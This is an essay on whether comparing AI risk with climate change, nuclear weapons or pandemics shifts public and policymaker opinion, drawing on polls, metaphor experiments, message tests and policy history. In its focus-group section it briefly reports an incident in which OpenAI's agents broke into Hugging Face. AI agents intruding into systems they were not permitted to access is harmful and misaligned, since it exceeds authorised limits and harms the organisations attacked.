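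AI campaigners may no longer gain much by avoiding the comparison, because Trump has made it to a far larger audience than any of them has reached. But they can still avoid confirming it. If they tell a Republican legislator that AI is the next climate change, they repeat the president's argument and reverse only its conclusion.

### Data centers belong to both debates

The Star illustrated its article on the two threats with a photograph of homes near a 1,000-acre data center that Meta is building in El Paso, Texas. Companies train and run AI in data centers, which get much of their electricity from fossil fuels, and this physically links AI to climate change. Prideaux writes about data centers as a climate problem, Engle includes them in his description of the threat from AI, and Trump attacks opponents of data centers and people who fear AI in the same sentence.

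Hattiangadi and colleagues expect AI to use 3% of the world's energy by 2030, with fossil fuels supplying most of the increase. They fear this could bring forward a tipping point for catastrophic climate change. Their figure is close to a 2025 forecast by the International Energy Agency that data centers of all kinds would use just under 3% of the world's electricity in 2030, up from about 1.5% in 2024. But that forecast covers only electricity, which is about a fifth of the energy people use.

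The effect on global temperature is small. The Agency estimated that data centers' electricity caused about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and that this might reach 300 million by 2035, or 500 million if AI grew very quickly. Ten years at the highest of these rates would add 5 billion tonnes. At 0.45°C for every 1,000 billion tonnes, the extra warming would be

0.005 × 0.45°C ≈ 0.002°C

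Companies have since announced far more construction, but even ten times these emissions would warm the world by only about 0.02°C in a decade. A larger concern is that a gas-fired power station built for a data center may run for decades, whatever happens to AI. Data centers' electricity demand is also concentrated. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that they used 4.4% of American electricity in 2023 and could use between 6.7% and 12% by 2028, which is enough to affect electricity bills and when coal plants close.

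AI companies reply that advanced AI will help solve the climate crisis. Hattiangadi and colleagues doubt that anyone will build such a system in time, since emissions would have to fall by 18% before the end of the decade for even a slim chance of avoiding climate catastrophe. AI could still help in smaller ways, such as running power grids more efficiently. But if Hopkins is right that climate change is mainly a failure of will, better technology won't be enough.

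This physical link makes the analogy harder to use, because people may confuse arguments about one problem with arguments about the other. Someone who says that AI is like climate change is talking about foresight and delay, but a listener may hear that AI is bad for the climate, which is a separate claim and calls for different remedies.

| Measure | Effect on emissions | Effect on the danger from advanced AI |
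|---|---|---|
| Stop building data centers | Lower | Slower development, unless companies build elsewhere |
| Run them on solar, wind or nuclear power | Lower | None |
| Make chips more efficient | Lower for each task, though companies may run more tasks | Possibly greater, because each calculation costs less |
| Limit the largest training runs | Slightly lower | Lower, if developers can't get round the limit |

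A climate campaigner and an AI safety campaigner can both oppose a gas-powered data center. If the company switches to nuclear power, it meets most of the climate campaigner's demands but none of the AI safety campaigner's.

Local opposition to data centers can still unite people who agree on little else. Raw Story reports that most Americans oppose data center development in their area, and many of them must be Republicans. That gives AI campaigners allies whom the climate comparison might have put off, though these allies may object only to noise or electricity bills, not to superintelligence.

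## Do such comparisons change what the public and policymakers think?

Campaigners are guessing how people will react to the climate comparison, whether they use it or avoid it. Researchers do not seem to have published an experiment that compared AI with climate change, nuclear weapons or a pandemic for some participants but not others. The nearest evidence comes from polls about the 2023 extinction statement, experiments with metaphors for crime, and tests of other messages about AI. The evidence on policymakers is mostly historical.

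### The experiment nobody seems to have run

Such an experiment would be simple. Researchers would show four randomly chosen groups the same short warning about AI. For three of the groups they would add a sentence comparing AI with climate change, nuclear war or a pandemic. Suppose 59% of people agree with the plain warning and a comparison raises that to 64%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of significance, each group would need about

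7.84 × (0.59 × 0.41 + 0.64 × 0.36) / 0.05² ≈ 1,480 people

That is roughly 6,000 people in all. At a dollar each, a common payment for short online tasks, participants would cost about $6,000.

Researchers could also record what people do, since agreeing with a statement takes little effort. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) tracked both opinions and signatures on real Change.org petitions in an experiment on AI and jobs with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy.

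The closest thing to a test so far is polling on the extinction statement, which puts AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* (Elsey and Moss, 2023) reports a poll of 2,407 American adults, taken a few days after the statement's release, which estimated that 59% agreed with it and 26% disagreed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with the same statement in July 2023, but only about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates did in 2024. None of these polls included a version without pandemics and nuclear war, so they can't show whether the comparison raised agreement. The agreement was also shallow, since 68% of respondents in Elsey and Moss's poll worried about AI's negative effects only a little or not at all.

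Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports why 31.2% of a new sample disagreed with the statement. The most common reason, which 36% of those who disagreed mentioned (about 11% of the whole sample), was that other problems matter more. Some objected to the comparison itself, and one wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad". Many brought up climate change, although the statement doesn't mention it. Younger people who disagreed were more likely than older ones to put other priorities first (43% versus 28%).

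These answers partly support the Effective Altruism Forum readers who thought many people would refuse to put AI on a par with climate change. Rethink Priorities warns that comparing AI with other major threats might provoke a backlash, but adds that people can reject the comparison and still consider AI a serious danger. For example, someone who thinks nuclear war is worse than AI may want strict rules for both.

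### Crime as a beast or a virus

Psychologists have done more work on metaphors for crime. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave 485 students a paragraph about Addison, an invented city where murders had risen from 330 to over 500 in three years. Half the students read that crime was a "wild beast preying on" the city, and half read the same statistics but with crime as a "virus infecting" it. Asked what Addison should do, 74% of the "beast" readers proposed enforcement, such as more police or harsher sentences, compared with 56% of the "virus" readers. The rest mostly proposed social reforms. Only 3% said the metaphor had influenced them, and most cited the statistics.

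Four further experiments examined how this effect works. A single word, "beast" or "virus", was enough to produce it. There was no effect when participants only thought of a synonym for one of these words before reading a text without the metaphor. In the last two experiments, participants chose which aspect of the problem to investigate. The metaphor affected their choice when it came in the first sentence but not when it came in the last, which suggests that it shapes how people take in what follows.

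Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers then ran four experiments, reported in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (2014), and found no effect of the metaphor in any of them. The largest had 1,026 participants, enough to detect a small effect.

| Experiment | Chose enforcement after "beast" | Chose enforcement after "virus" |
|---|---|---|
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, several metaphorical phrases | 74% | 56% |
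| One metaphorical word | 71% | 54% |
| A synonym task before a text without the metaphor | 64% | 65% |
| Choosing what to investigate, metaphor first | 40% | 22% |
| Choosing what to investigate, metaphor last | 31% | 36% |
| Steen and colleagues' largest experiment, first choice of policy | 53% | 55% |

Steen and colleagues also included a neutral version of the text that called crime a "problem", and 56% of its readers in the largest experiment put enforcement first. In two of the experiments, they asked for people's preferences before and after reading. Reading about rising crime made people favor enforcement more, whichever word the text used. Among American participants, the average preference for enforcement rose from 0.75 to 1.15 on a scale from 0 to 2.

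The original researchers, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* that the coding of one answer was out of date. Participants had chosen from a list that included neighbourhood watch programmes, which people had earlier rated as closer to enforcement but by 2014 rated as closer to reform. When the researchers recoded that option, they found the effect again, even in Steen and colleagues' data. Recoding alone would be a weak defence, because researchers who recode answers after seeing the results can easily find what they hope to find, and the older rating came from only 35 people. But they also ran a new experiment with 521 people that avoided this problem by offering only two options, more street patrols or better schools, and the metaphor affected people's choices there too.

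Christmann and Göhring's 2016 replication, *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, did little to settle the dispute. With 115 participants, they found the expected difference only when they used a one-sided test and excluded answers that mixed enforcement and reform equally. The effect is probably real, but smaller and less reliable than the 18-point gap in the first experiment.

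These results don't transfer easily to the climate comparison. Very few participants in the crime experiments thought the metaphor had influenced them, but "AI is like climate change" is an explicit claim that listeners can dispute, as people disputed the comparison with nuclear war.

In 2017, Stephen Flusberg and colleagues reported on an experiment about climate change in which about 3,000 Americans read a short article that described efforts to limit warming as a "war" or a "race". The war metaphor made people see more urgency and risk, and made them more willing to save energy. This is relevant to AI because politicians already call its development a race. But everyone is on the same side in a race against climate change, whereas the opponent in the AI race is usually China. Calling both a race can therefore encourage people to support restrictions to limit warming but oppose restrictions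 on AI.

### What warnings about AI do

Warnings can change opinions about AI more than word choice can. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) had 815 Americans read articles about AI and answer questions before and after. Most read neutral explanations of chatbots or recommendation systems, written either with humanlike terms for AI, such as "think", or without them. The humanlike wording had little or no effect on their views.

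The other 97 participants read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks. Afterwards they viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing. Hou and colleagues calculated Bayes factors, which measure how much better a change explains the data than no change does, of about 147,000 for AI's effect on society and 37 for safety testing. Bayes factors don't measure the size of a change. The data were inconclusive for eight of the 13 outcomes, including fear of losing control of AI, and suggested little or no change in the other three.

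One of the excerpts included a warning that AI might "soon rival the immense power of nuclear weapons". All 97 people read this along with many other alarming claims, so nobody can tell how much the nuclear comparison contributed. Hou and colleagues suggest that content may matter more than wording. An analogy is partly content, because it gives people a reason to expect one thing to resemble another. The weak effect of humanlike wording therefore doesn't show that analogies also have weak effects.

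The survey at the Harvard bookshop where Nate Soares spoke has a similar limitation. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that attendees' median estimate of the risk from AI rose from 50% before the event to 70% afterwards. The evening's arguments evidently moved an audience that was already worried, but the survey doesn't show which arguments did so.

### A real incident may work better than an analogy

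In the summer of 2026, the research firm Engagious played scripts about AI risk to focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show their reactions. The July script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei did. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. For August, the firm replaced the three executives with an account of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports a "sizable persuasive effect". Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

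This evidence is only suggestive. Engagious gives no sample size and did not assign people to the scripts at random. It also changed other parts of the script between the rounds, for example by acknowledging that the risks sounded like science fiction. Participants in August came up with their own comparisons, including *The Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and episodes of *Star Trek*. Audiences may supply their own analogies from film or television if a campaigner doesn't offer one.

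Participants in the July groups supported all six policies that Engagious tested, including mandatory incident reporting and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If that holds more widely, campaigners may not need to persuade people that AI resembles any other disaster to win support for moderate rules. A long halt would be different, because it makes little sense to someone who doesn't expect a catastrophe.

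The metaphors people choose can also reflect opinions they already hold. *From tools to thieves* (2025) asks members of the public for metaphors about AI because people often struggle to describe their attitudes to new technology directly. For example, a worker who calls AI a thief may have feared for their job before they thought of the metaphor.

### Existential risk comes last

When people have to choose between messages, they prefer those about jobs and children. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. The team came from the agency Blue State, the think tank Centre for Future Generations and the Seismic Foundation, which wants to raise public concern about AI.

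Messages about jobs scored highest on average. Messages about children came second and had the most consistent results. Existential risk came last and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though it ranked fourth of six among 18- to 24-year-olds. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, especially with Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

The test ranks messages but doesn't measure whether any of them changed an opinion. The top message might only repeat what people already think, and even the lowest-ranked one could still persuade them. With only three messages per theme, a single line about AI as a therapist pulled down the whole mental health theme, and badly written messages might have done the same to existential risk. People in focus groups cared deeply about their jobs, the winning theme, but they often thought it was up to them to retrain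 and rarely saw AI's effect on work as a reason for political action.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations for why existential risk fared poorly: people avoid thinking about death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they have no personal experience of anything like an AI takeover. An analogy might help with the last of these by connecting AI to something people have experienced. The researchers think the film *The Day After* (1983) changed opinions about nuclear war partly because its viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many had lived through the Second World War. By the same reasoning, a comparison with Covid should work better than one with an asteroid strike, because people remember the pandemic but have no memory of a strike. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* also recommends analogies that are easy to imagine, but its evidence is about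 vivid stories rather than analogies.

### Where AI ranks among people's worries

The public has usually ranked climate change above AI. GovAI's *Appendix C* reports a 2018 survey in which Americans, on average, saw a 45% chance of harmful consequences from AI and a 56% chance of a failure to address climate change. They rated the impact of the two almost equally, at 2.29 for AI and 2.25 for climate on a scale from 0 (minimal) to 4 (catastrophic). In British polling by Rethink Priorities, AI was also much less of a concern than climate change or nuclear weapons.

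In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, respondents considered AI a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Yet 57% were concerned about AI's effects on jobs and 60% about its effects on relationships. People may rank "AI" low because they think of its effects as problems with work or family life.

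All these surveys predate the Hugging Face attack and the alarm of September 2026, so AI may have risen in the rankings since. As long as climate change ranks higher, the comparison could help or hurt the case for AI policy. Someone who worries about the climate might conclude that AI deserves similar attention, or might object, like the people who rejected the extinction statement, that climate change is more urgent. For the many Republicans who don't consider climate change a major threat, the comparison gives little reason to worry about AI.

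### Five stages where analogies can shape policy

Policymakers also encounter analogies outside campaign messages. Maas's survey *AI is Like…* describes five stages at which analogies can affect what happens to a technology. For each stage, the table gives an example from Maas and another possible explanation.

| Stage | Maas's example | What else might explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing the technology | Calling electric cars "computers on wheels" helped keep engineers and investors interested in the 2000s | Improving batteries |
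| Studying its effects | Comparing software code with legal texts drew in legal scholars | Code was already affecting people's rights |
| Setting the agenda | A focus on gruesome injuries helped campaigns against blinding lasers and landmines, but worked less well against "killer robots" | Armies may value autonomous weapons more |
| Designing policy | Comparisons with asbestos and genetically modified crops shaped early debates on nanotechnology | Scientists had similar safety questions about all three |
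| Making and applying law | American courts treated search engines like newspaper editorials in censorship cases | Judges already had law on publishers' free speech |

Maas's most striking case is the Soviet Union. In the early 1950s, an anti-American campaign attacked cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, as a "bourgeois pseudoscience". Soviet philosophers rejected the comparison between people and machines, and researchers came to treat computers as tools to think with rather than as machines that think. The Soviet Academy of Sciences did not recognise the term "AI" until 1987, when the United States was already several years into a $1 billion programme to build thinking machines. The Soviet state prized computers, so a lack of interest in them can't explain the difference. But the philosophers rejected the comparison for political reasons, so politics may explain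 most of it.

Analogies with climate change and nuclear weapons mostly matter when governments set the agenda and design policy. *AI is Like…* points out that when people propose an IPCC or an International Atomic Energy Agency for AI, they bring in assumptions about which of AI's problems need a global body and whether governments could create one. The same comparison can also lead to different institutions. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) notes that António Guterres proposed an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, while Altman suggested a national one like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees American nuclear power plants.

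An example from the same survey shows how hard it is to tell cause from effect. For over a decade, the American military called the internet and related systems "cyberspace" and treated them as a domain of conflict, like land or sea. Maas says this expanded the military's role in cybersecurity and supported the creation of US Cyber Command. But the military may have chosen the term because it already wanted a larger role.

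### Did the analogy influence the decision or justify it?

The political scientist Yuen Foong Khong studied this problem in *Analogies at War* (1992), which examines the American decisions in 1965 to bomb North Vietnam and send ground troops to the South. Officials compared Vietnam with the Korean War, the appeasement of Hitler at Munich and France's defeat at Dien Bien Phu. Sceptics thought officials had picked these comparisons to justify to the public decisions made for other reasons. Khong read records of private meetings and interviewed former officials, and found that they had also used the analogies among themselves.

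The details of the decisions are stronger evidence. China had entered the Korean War in 1950 as American forces approached its border, and President Johnson's advisers feared that it would do the same in Vietnam. That fear helps explain why Johnson chose gradual bombing over the heavier attacks that military leaders wanted. A general wish to stop communism would have been consistent with either choice. Khong also found that officials often used analogies badly. George Ball, a senior diplomat, pointed out important differences between Korea and Vietnam, but didn't change the decision.

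Khong's approach suggests what to look for in decisions about AI.

| Evidence | Suggests influence | Suggests justification |
|---|---|---|
| When the analogy first appears | Before officials choose a policy | After they have chosen |
| Where they use it | In private meetings as well as speeches | Only in public |
| How well it fits the details | It explains choices that their interests leave open | It would fit almost any choice |
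| What happens if it fails | They reconsider the policy | They keep the policy and find another analogy |

The "race" with China looks more like a justification, at least for some of the people who invoke it. In 2025, Senator Ted Cruz announced a hearing called "Winning the AI Race" and said that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that officials and AI companies use this kind of language strategically to get rid of regulation. Cruz's record fits that account. In 2014, he opposed rules for internet providers using a different analogy, calling net neutrality "Obamacare for the Internet". Even so, an analogy that one senator uses to justify a settled view may influence an undecided colleague.

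The comparison with social media evidently doesn't determine which policy legislators choose, since Senator Blumenthal used it to argue for licences and they have mostly advanced bills about children and chatbots. It may have made legislators more willing to act, especially in California, but they might have responded to Adam Raine's death just as quickly if nobody had mentioned social media.

The IPCC was probably a partial model for the UN's AI panel. But the analogy doesn't explain why governments have no say over the AI panel's text. The dispute between developing and richer countries over this looks more like a conflict of interests than a disagreement about history. The analogy may help explain why governments created a scientific panel at all, but bargaining explains much of the panel's design.

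Khong could read records that were decades old, whereas most private papers about AI policy are still closed. Researchers can interview officials now, before they forget what persuaded them, and compare early drafts of bills with later speeches. They could also run experiments. For example, ControlAI, which briefs British legislators in person, could mention climate change in a random half of its meetings and compare how many legislators in each half sign its statement. But it would need about 680 legislators in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 15% in the share who sign. That is nearly every member of both houses of Parliament, so the experiment could realistically detect only a much larger effect.
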